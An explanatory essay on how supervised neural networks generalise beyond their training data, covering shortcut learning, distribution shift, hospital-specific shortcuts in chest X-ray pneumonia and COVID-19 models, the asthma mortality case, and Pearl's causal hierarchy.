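# How supervised neural networks generalise beyond their training data, and what a fitted input-output mapping leaves out

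## How a network is fitted to labelled data, and what lies outside that data

Supervised learning is a kind of machine learning that adjusts a program to match examples labelled with the correct answers. The program is very often a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called parameters. To make a network that names the animal in a photograph, someone collects photographs, labels each with the right name, and runs a training procedure that changes the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels. The network then usually does well on new photographs from the same collection, but it often does much worse on photographs from elsewhere, sometimes including ones that no person would find harder.

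Researchers have documented such failures for more than thirty years and still disagree about what they show. Some take them as a sign that a network only matches inputs to outputs, which falls short of reasoning. Others attribute the failures to particular training sets and network designs, and think better ones would prevent them. To weigh these views, it helps to know what training does and does not ensure.

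### Training, step by step

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, use the task of telling electrons from protons by the energy each leaves in a detector. An example consists of an input x (the readings of the detector's sensors) and a label y, which is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. A simulator generates the examples, so the labels are known from the start. The network computes a number f(x) from the readings, and a loss function measures how far that number lies from the label. Here the loss is the squared difference, (y − f(x))². Its average over all n training examples,

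R = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²,

is the *empirical risk*, and training means making R small.

The usual method is gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out how fast R would rise if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers R:

new parameters = old parameters − λ × (gradient of R),

where λ, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Then it does the same again, many times over. Take an invented case with a single parameter w, where f(x) = w·x and the training examples are x = 1 with label 2 and x = 2 with label 4. Starting from w = 0 with λ = 0.1, the gradient is −10, so w moves to 1. Further steps take it to 1.5, then 1.75, and on towards 2, where R is zero. Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, but the loop is the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) accordingly describes supervised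 deep learning, as far as generalisation goes, as empirical risk minimisation over sets of neural networks.

The function that the network computes after training is the *fitted mapping*. A low R does not show that this mapping works on new inputs, since a table that stored every training input with its label would reach R = 0 but give no output for any other input. The experimenter therefore holds back some examples as a test set and measures the loss, or the share of wrong answers, on those. The *training distribution* is the source of the examples, described by the probability of each pair of input and label. A test on unseen examples from that same source is an *in-distribution test*. A much higher loss on the test set than on the training set indicates overfitting. Duarte and colleagues warn against using the test set for any design decision; a separate validation set is used for that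 purpose.

### What the guarantee covers

Why should agreement with a sample carry over to the rest of the source? Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out a standard answer for an idealised learner. Write every possible rule in some fixed code, so that each has a length in bits, with no codeword forming the start of another. The learner picks the shortest rule that fits all n training examples. If the examples are independent draws from the source, and some rule of finite length labels them all correctly, then with probability at least 1 − δ

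error ≤ (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where L is the length of the chosen rule and the error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw.

The proof has two steps. First, a rule whose true error is p fits n independent examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np), so any one bad rule is unlikely to fit the training set. Second, the proof must account for the many bad rules, one of which might fit by luck. The code limits this risk because at most 2^k rules have a length of k bits or fewer. If each rule of length L is allowed a probability δ·2^(−L) of fitting by luck, these probabilities add up to at most δ, and solving e^(−np) = δ·2^(−L) for p gives the bound.

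With invented figures of 1,000 bits for the rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 693.1 + 4.6, and the error is at most about 0.7%. Raising the confidence by cutting δ to one in a million increases the limit only to 0.71%, because nearly all of the numerator comes from the length of the rule.

People don't train networks by trying rules in order of length, and the bound does not transfer easily to the networks they do train. A network with a million parameters at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to write down if every parameter is listed. With the same 100,000 examples, the formula then gives an upper limit above 200 for the error rate, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient descent tended towards solutions of low complexity, so the shortest-rule learner is a reasonable but crude model of gradient training. In practice, the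 evidence that a given network works on new data from its own source comes from the held-out test.

Both the bound and the held-out test cover only inputs that the source produces. Any other input has probability zero, so a rule can be wrong on all of them without increasing its error. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the label is "yes" if a string consists of some 0s followed by equally many 1s. Suppose the training set contains every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 are labelled "yes", so a rule that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else fits perfectly, and it may well be shorter than a rule that counts. But it wrongly rejects 000111. The shortest-rule learner can pick this lookup rule, and its guarantee still holds.

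### Overfitting and shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) made the same point with images in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They generated 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. A network of three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer below, reached 100% accuracy. When both shapes could appear anywhere in the image, accuracy fell to 51.0%. A rule based on location would score about the same, because a shape placed at random lands in its old quarters about half the time.

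Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules into four classes, each contained in the one above it:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Star if there is a white pixel" is one of these, because both shapes are white.
2. Rules that fit the training images. A rule that gets this far and then fails on new images from the same source has overfitted.
3. Rules that also pass the in-distribution test. Classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all qualify.
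4. The intended rule, which also holds when the source changes. Here that is classification by shape.

A *shortcut* is a rule that belongs to the third class but not to the fourth. Overfitting and shortcuts both look like a failure to generalise, but they need different tests. An ordinary test set can detect overfitting but not a shortcut, because the link between location and label holds in the test set too. Such a link is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in the training data and breaks under the shift of interest. More images of the same kind would not help either. *Underspecification* occurs when several functions pass the same training and in-distribution tests but behave differently elsewhere. Researchers can measure it by training the same network several times.

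"Intended" refers to a human purpose. Nothing in the 4,000 images indicates that shape is the right feature and location the wrong one, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that no network could infer this from the images.

They also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position. This one averages the results over the whole image before classifying it, so location hardly affects its output. It scored 100% on both the training images and the images with the shapes moved. This result rules out the location shortcut, but not a rule that counts white pixels, because the moved stars were still larger than the moved moons. Only a test with varied sizes could show whether the network used shape or counted pixels. A claim that a network generalises beyond its training distribution therefore has to specify the change in the data under which it remained accurate.

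### Ways in which a source can change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the data on which a network is tested or used. Statisticians distinguish three kinds according to which probabilities change.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the right label for each input stays the same. The moved stars and moons are an example.

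Under *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Duarte and colleagues discuss this for particle detectors, where physicists often train on equal numbers of two classes although one is very rare in the experiment. In an invented example, a network trained on equal numbers gives a particle a probability of 0.9 of being a proton, or odds of nine to one. If only one particle in a thousand is really a proton, correcting for this with Bayes' theorem multiplies those odds by 1/999, and the probability drops to about 0.009. Someone who knows the label frequencies in both the training data and the experiment can make this correction without retraining the network.

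In *concept shift*, the correct label for the same input changes, as when users of a mail filter decide that a newsletter they once wanted is junk. A rule that was correct for the old labels will then be wrong for some of the new ones, so these errors are weak evidence of how well the network learned.

Covariate shift in particular covers situations that have little in common, and experiments on one may not apply to another. Rare inputs are part of the training distribution, but an average can hide errors on them. A network with an overall error of 0.7% may be wrong every time on a kind of input that makes up 0.5% of the source. New combinations of familiar features can fall outside the training distribution. For example, a network trained on red circles and blue squares may be tested on a red square, which had probability zero in training even though its colour and shape both appeared there.

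Accuracy can also drop sharply on inputs longer than those used in training. Yang and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10 while writing out every intermediate step. Within the lengths used in training, its accuracy was at least 99.6%. It fell to 24.5% on written-out computations between 1.25 and 1.5 times the longest allowed in training, and to 9.7% beyond five times that length, roughly what guessing among ten digits would give. A second network, trained on the same computations but shown only the subproblem it was currently solving, scored 99.3% and 76.4% at those lengths. Most of the difference came from what each network could read at each step, so the length of the computation alone does not explain the first network's drop in accuracy.

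A new task changes what the network has to predict. The star-and-moon network, for example, has no output for the number of points on a star. It needs further training to give one, and the interesting question is how much of what it already computes internally is useful for the new task.

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation* means giving correct outputs on inputs from a source that differs from the training distribution in a stated way. *OOD detection* means flagging an input as unusual. A system can do either without the other. The convolutional network classified the moved shapes correctly but flagged nothing, while a detector can reject an image of random noise without classifying it. Random noise has no correct class, so Geirhos and colleagues require a good OOD test to have a well-defined intended answer as well as a clear shift. Networks also do not reliably flag unusual inputs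 on their own. Geirhos and colleagues describe standard image classifiers that labelled an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

A common simplification is that networks interpolate between their training examples and fail when they extrapolate. Mathematicians make this exact with the *convex hull* of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a line, the hull is the segment from the smallest to the largest, and for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. Predicting the output for a new input counts as interpolation if the input is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

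An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and in such spaces almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training examples. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. The theorem describes a limit, but as a rough guide it implies that about 11 trillion examples are needed at d = 100, and even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions. The reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives, is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface.

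Most test images fall outside the hull of the training images even when the hull is computed from a network's internal activity instead of pixels, once enough dimensions are included. Balestriero and colleagues took an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which summarises each picture in 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of those numbers, picked at random, 90% of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. By this definition, nearly every item in an ordinary in-distribution test is an extrapolation, including those that networks get right. The definition also does not distinguish the star-and-moon test that the plain network passed from the one it failed.

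Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the count of internal numbers in a network, such as 512, overstates the true dimension. He trained a second network to compress the 128 internal numbers of small image classifiers, and found that eight numbers, or even four, kept the accuracy almost unchanged. In that compressed space, the great majority of test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can mislead. In their example, each corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the others, yet standard methods for drawing the corners in two dimensions make many look like interior points. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers this concern, because his compression keeps the information used for classification.

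Even in the compressed space, he saw no obvious relation between accuracy and the share of test images inside the hull, so the choice of space matters less than it seems. Closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better. Both papers are therefore evidence against using the hull to measure how hard a test is. Describing how the two sources differ, such as in new positions or longer strings, is more useful than classifying test data as inside or outside the hull.

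### Why the data cannot settle the matter

The earlier one-parameter network ended at f(x) = 2x. That function fits both training examples, but so does 2x + c·(x − 1)·(x − 2) for every value of c, because the added term is zero at x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 3, the function 2x gives 6 and the others give 6 + 2c, which can be any number. A third example would rule out most of these alternatives, but multiplying the added term by another factor for each new example produces more of them, so no finite set of examples determines the function's value at an input outside the set.

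The *no-free-lunch* theorems generalise this. Suppose there are two possible labels and k inputs that were not in the training data. Averaged over all 2^k ways to label those inputs, every learner gets exactly half of them right, whether it is a large network or guesses at random. Geirhos and colleagues cite this work when they remark that data cannot replace assumptions.

Generalisation beyond the data is still possible. The average gives every labelling the same weight, and the overwhelming majority of labellings follow no pattern, unlike the sources people care about. The theorems do establish that success on inputs outside the training data cannot come from the examples alone. The other contribution is called *inductive bias*: whatever makes a learner settle on one function rather than another when both fit the training data. In the toy case it was the decision to consider only functions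 of the form w·x. In the star-and-moon case it was the convolutional design, which made location hard to use and so left the other features. Geirhos and colleagues list architecture, loss function, optimisation method and the choice of training data as sources of inductive bias. How gradient descent comes to favour some features over others is a separate research subject.

### Next-word prediction

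Language models are also trained on labelled pairs, but the labels come from the text itself rather than from people. The sentence "Water boils at a hundred degrees" gives the input "Water" with the label "boils", then the input "Water boils" with the label "at", and so on to the end. For each input, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (in practice, to every word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually follows, and gradient descent lowers the average loss as before. Yang and colleagues trained their arithmetic-writing networks on pairs of this form.

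The simple bound above does not apply directly to ordinary prose, because neighbouring passages are not independent and many different words can follow the same beginning. Its main restriction still applies, so a low average loss on held-out text is evidence only about text from the same source. For a language model, that source may be a large and mixed share of everything people have put online, which can make it hard to tell whether a given test question lies outside it.

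## Two pneumonia predictors and the correlations they learned

In medicine, data from a new source often means data from a new hospital. An *internal* test is in-distribution because it uses held-out images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. An *external* test uses images from a hospital that supplied none. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran both kinds of test on networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The best internal score depended heavily on where each image came from.

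### Three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 frontal X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. Of these, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues trained the same convolutional design on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They kept all the Indiana images for testing the pneumonia networks.

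They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The network gives each image a score, and AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
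|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did clearly worse at the other one. The drops in Indiana were within the margin of error, which was wide because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Strangely, the network trained on both hospitals ranked the pooled images far better (0.931) than the images from either hospital alone.

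An invented example shows how this can happen. Two hospitals contribute 100 images each, with pneumonia rates of 30% and 2%. A rule ignores the picture and gives every image from the first hospital a score of 0.30 and every image from the second a score of 0.02. There are 32 images with pneumonia and 168 without, which makes 32 × 168 = 5,376 pairs. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the sick patient is from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second (30 × 98 = 2,940 pairs). It gets the reverse case wrong (2 × 70 = 140 pairs) and ties on the remaining 2,296. Its AUC is therefore

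(2,940 + 2,296/2) / 5,376 = 0.76.

Within either hospital, the rule gives every patient the same score, so its AUC there is 0.5 and it can't help a doctor tell which patients are more likely to have pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues did the same calculation on their own data. Ranking the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network can only use this if it can tell the hospitals apart, so the researchers trained another network to do that. It correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the corners would not have hidden the hospital, though, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

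This result shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five artificial training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the way the cases were divided between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, pooled internal test | AUC, Indiana |
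|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals have equal pneumonia rates, the internal and external scores agree. As the rates move apart, the hospital becomes a better predictor of the label, and the internal score rises while the external score does not. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut also made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the error margins on the Indiana scores overlap.

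The jointly trained network apparently learned about as much from the pictures as the two networks trained at a single hospital, and it also used the hospital cue. The hospital is the same for every image within Mount Sinai or within NIH, so the cue can't help there, yet the joint network still had AUCs of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Those scores are close to what the single-hospital networks reached on their own hospitals' images, and the joint network scored highest of the three in Indiana. These results don't support a reading as strong as that of Geirhos and colleagues, who retell the study as one in which a network predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

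Shortcuts may also exist within a single hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8% respectively. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one set with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only after looking through images by hand. But a rule based on the department alone would have an AUC of only about 0.51 on these images, because the rates are similar and few images came from the emergency department. This shortcut therefore can't account for much of the 0.805.

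The hospitals' labels also differed. A text-processing program produced the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports, and it counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. NIH and Indiana used stricter labels. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore come from different definitions of "pneumonia", in which case changing hospitals involved some concept shift as well as a change in the images.

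False alarms show the practical damage for a clinic more clearly than AUC does. Zech and colleagues set the jointly trained network's threshold separately for each test set so that it caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, it wrongly flagged 29% of the healthy images in the pooled test set and 77% of those in the Indiana set.

### COVID-19 and the limits of external testing

The hospital shortcut is strongest when all the positive cases come from one place and all the negative cases from another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers assembled their data this way. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied the method in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021) to see what networks learned from it. Their positive examples were 408 images from an online collection, gathered largely from scientific publications, and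 their negative examples were the 112,120 NIH images. A rule that perfectly separates these two sources also gets every label right.

The networks did very well on held-out images from this mixture but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Valencia data, expecting fewer shortcuts because all the images came from one region. These networks also did well on held-out images from their own data set and badly on the other data set. The gap remained with smaller networks. It also remained when a Valencia image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in what the labels meant is unlikely to explain it.

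To find the shortcuts, the researchers used saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it affects the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left/right markers, the image edges or the shoulders. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. In this pair, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size had much less effect. The swap is stronger evidence than a saliency map because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result.

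External tests can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or from back to front, at both new and familiar hospitals. If COVID-19 patients differ from others in these respects at both hospitals, a network can use the differences to pass the external test. They inferred from the shortcuts they found that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease in the lungs, but they had no direct measure of how much those signs contributed.

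DeGrave told his university's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. Some later data sets also look better. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. In its tests, image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in a popular COVID-19 collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections made by medical professionals. The tests covered only those kinds of shortcut.

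### More recent tests at new hospitals

More recent studies differ on how much performance a network loses when it moves to a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 on the NIH images to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. Each comparison covers only the findings that the two data sets share, so the NIH averages differ. They think the AUC rose in Hanoi because the labels were cleaner, since panels of five radiologists labelled those images, while a program had extracted the NIH labels from reports.

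The thresholds did much worse. A threshold is the score above which the network reports a finding, and Chapagai and colleagues kept the ones that worked best on NIH images. The convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH, but only one of 121 cases (0.8%) at Stanford. Its AUC for oedema at Stanford was still 0.83. AUC can stay high when detection drops because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score falls by the same amount, their order stays the same, but almost none reach the old threshold.

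A hospital can correct this particular fault by choosing new thresholds on a sample of its own labelled images. It has to check those images first because the error can go in either direction. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, mostly found the opposite error at new hospitals, where their networks caught most true cases but raised far too many false alarms.

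Rafferty and Rajan also found much larger losses in ranking. They trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested each network on the other three. The AUC of one network trained on NIH images fell from 0.921 to 0.516 on Stanford images, which is close to guessing, although Chapagai and colleagues had moved a similar network between the same two hospitals with little loss. The studies used different labels, findings and image selections, any of which may matter. Differences between hospitals alone can't easily explain some of Rafferty and Rajan's results. Of two closely related networks trained on Stanford images, one scored 0.590 on images from Spain and the other 0.880, higher than its 0.816 on Stanford images. This could be underspecification, but there's no way to tell because each network was trained only once.

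Other medical models vary in how well they perform at new hospitals. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* reviews 84 studies of risk scores for intensive care, where AUC fell by 0.037 on average at new hospitals, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* cites ultrasound models that maintained their performance across hospitals and scanners after training on 17,119 images from 20 centres in eight countries. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered included an external test.

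DeGrave and colleagues had recommended saliency maps and similar tools as a safeguard. Chapagai and colleagues tested these maps and found that they could not warn a doctor that a particular prediction was wrong. Error detection based on the network's confidence improved by at most 0.011 in AUC when they added a measure of how well the map focused on the chest. In Hanoi, adding this measure made detection worse for the convolutional network, because better-focused maps were associated with correct findings there but slightly associated with wrong ones at NIH. Maps may still help researchers find a shortcut that recurs across many images, which is how DeGrave and colleagues used them.

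A network's dependence on its training distribution can show even when the hospital stays the same. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang (2025) used clinical information from before the X-ray to estimate how likely each patient was to have a condition. When he matched or reweighted patients so that this estimate no longer predicted the label, the networks did worse. Some training methods try to remove such dependence. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes one that trains a network to make its output independent of the direction from which the X-rays came.

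Testing a network at other hospitals won't expose a misleading correlation that also holds at those hospitals. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) describe networks for detecting a collapsed lung. Many of the training images show patients who already have a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, so a network can learn to look for the tube. As Zech and colleagues pointed out, doctors use such treatments everywhere, so such a network might generalise well to new hospitals and still be of little use for patients who haven't been treated yet.

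### Asthma and the risk of dying

The second pneumonia predictor had a purer form of this problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method based on a weighted sum of the patient's features.

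The researchers chose the simpler method anyway. Another model, which learned readable rules from the same records, had produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They also knew that the hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that these patients died less often than others. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it to check, or to look for similar patterns that no one had thought of.

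Unlike the hospital shortcut, the link between asthma and survival was real. A held-out test would confirm it, and so would an external test at any hospital that also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. The model was right about who would die under existing care. But using its predictions as planned, to send low-risk patients home, would have caused a concept shift, because asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that made their risk low.

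Caruana and colleagues' solution was a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and terms for some pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models, and a doctor could see the asthma term and correct it. But the doctor needs knowledge from outside the records to choose the correct value.

### Two worlds with the same records

An invented example shows how little the records contain. A hospital has treated 10,000 pneumonia patients. All 1,000 of those with asthma went to intensive care, and 50 of them (5%) died. Of the 9,000 others, 990 (11%) died.

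In two hypothetical worlds, every asthmatic patient receives intensive care and 5% of them die. Without that care, 20% would die in the first world but still only 5% in the second, perhaps because people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. Since no asthmatic patient went without intensive care, both worlds produce exactly the same records, and a network trained on them will learn the same fitted mapping and get the same test scores in both.

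Now the hospital starts sending its asthmatic patients home. Of the next 1,000, about 200 die in the first world and about 50 in the second. The hospital could not have predicted which would happen by improving the training or by adding a million more records of the same kind, because nobody had followed this policy and so the records contain no outcomes under it.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions like these into three levels, which he and Dana Mackenzie explain for general readers in *The Book of Why* (2018).

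*Association* concerns how variables vary together in the data as they come. One question at this level is "How often do pneumonia patients with asthma die?", written P(death | asthma). Training on passively collected examples is meant to answer questions at this level.

*Intervention* is about what would happen if someone acted. For example, P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)) is the rate at which asthmatic patients would die if we gave none of them intensive care. The *do* means that someone sets the treatment regardless of what would normally determine it. This rate can differ a lot from the death rate among asthmatic patients who did not get intensive care, because doctors may have judged those patients to be in less danger.

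*Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened to a particular individual under a different action, given what did happen. An example is whether a patient who died at home would have lived in intensive care.

Even a perfect experiment can fail to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose a drug trial finds that 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, so that the same patients die either way, or it may save one tenth of the patients and kill a different tenth. Both possibilities give the same trial results, but a patient who died after taking the drug would have died without it in the first case and lived in the second.

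### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard, 2022) proves that such gaps between levels are normal. The theorem concerns *structural causal models*. Each variable in such a model has a function that computes its value from some of the other variables and from unobserved random influences. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value. The complete model determines the answers to questions on all three levels.

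For a given model, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every other model that matches its answers on the lower level also matches them on the higher one. The two hospital worlds show no collapse, since they agree on every association but disagree about an intervention. According to the *causal hierarchy theorem*, the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero. Roughly, a model picked at random from a smooth distribution over all models would have zero probability of showing a collapse.

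The result assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and causal relations that form no loops. Every model of this kind counts as a candidate, so the learner begins with no other causal assumptions. The learner also knows the lower level exactly, as if from unlimited data. This last condition makes the result stronger, because more data of the same kind cannot close the gap.

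Despite the theorem, records can partly answer some causal questions. For example, the invented hospital might have kept 100 of its 1,000 asthmatic patients on an ordinary ward, where 10 died. How the other 900 would have fared without intensive care is unknown, so if nobody had received it, the total deaths could have been anywhere from 10 to 910. That range, 1% to 91%, rules out some answers but is too wide to be much use.

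"Almost all models" also deserves some caution, because it refers to the space of all possible models, and the real world could be special. People can make the same reply to the no-free-lunch theorems. Anyone who makes it here still has to say how the world is special, which amounts to making a causal assumption.

### What can supply the missing information

The most direct way to tell the two worlds apart is an experiment. If the hospital randomly assigned asthmatic patients to intensive care or an ordinary ward, 100 patients on the ordinary ward would be enough to show a clear difference, with about 20 deaths in the first world and about 5 in the second. But no hospital should run this experiment if it has good reason to think it is in the first world.

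Causal assumptions can sometimes replace an experiment. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients had severe pneumonia and 600 had mild pneumonia, and that doctors kept some of each group out of intensive care:

| Severity | Patients | Without intensive care | Deaths among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 50 | 22 (44%) |
| Mild | 600 | 300 | 12 (4%) |

The overall death rate without intensive care is 34 out of 350, or 9.7%. This is too optimistic, because most of the untreated patients were mild cases. Weighting each group's death rate by its share of all asthmatic patients gives

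0.4 × 44% + 0.6 × 4% = 20%,

which is the rate to expect if nobody received intensive care. The calculation uses only passive records, but it is valid only if severity is the one thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and the chance of death. The records cannot establish that. It also requires some untreated patients in each group, and in the original two worlds there were none.

A third source is text. A language model learns passively, but much of what people write reports the results of actions, including clinical trials. The statement that asthmatic patients died more often when they were denied intensive care supplies the fact missing from the hospital's records. So the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't show that a system trained on text must stay at the level of association when it answers medical questions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) accepts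 that text contains causal facts and argues that language models mostly recite them. If so, a model could get well-known cases right and fail on causal structures that nobody has written about. The theorem doesn't settle this question, which needs experiments on language models.

Pearl has used the three levels to argue that ordinary machine learning is only curve fitting. The theorem supports him when the data come purely from passive observation and no causal assumptions are added.

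### Adapting to many shifts requires causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it copes with many distribution shifts, rather than what it can learn from its data. An agent here is any system that makes decisions and is scored on them, which includes a classifier. The shifts come from interventions on the variables in the agent's environment, and from mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has taken place and may adjust to it. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent does nearly as well as possible under all of these shifts, then someone who sees only its decisions can work out an approximate causal model of the environment.

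The two hospital worlds can illustrate how the proof works. An agent has to predict whether each asthmatic patient will live or die, and scores a point when it is right. A share q of its patients are in a ward without intensive care. The rest are in an invented ward where everyone dies. The agent knows q but can't tell which ward a patient is in. If patients without intensive care die at a rate p, the overall death rate is

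q·p + (1 − q).

The best prediction is "dies" when the probability of death is above one half, and "lives" when it is below. An ideal agent switches predictions at q = 0.625 in the world where p is 20%, and at about q = 0.526 in the world where p is 5%. By raising q in steps and noting where the agent switches, an observer can therefore calculate p, the effect of an intervention that the hospital's records did not determine. The full proof repeats this kind of measurement for other variables to reconstruct which ones influence which.

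The result requires that the agent's decisions affect its score without changing the variables that the score depends on, as with a forecast but not a treatment. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, since an agent that could always give the same answer would not need to know anything about the environment. The result holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions. If an agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the recovered model contains errors, which grow as the shortfall grows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can find decisions that do well under these shifts.

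The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent that handles all these shifts must have received information about interventions, whether from experiments, training in many altered environments or built-in assumptions. It implies that the agent's decisions across the shifts carry the same information as a diagram of causes, but not that the agent contains anything like one.

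The possible shifts also far outnumber those any hospital study has covered. Mount Sinai, NIH and Indiana are only three environments, and nobody chose the differences between them to isolate a cause. A network that passed external tests at a dozen hospitals could still be wrong about how asthmatic patients would fare without intensive care if all twelve hospitals gave them intensive care.

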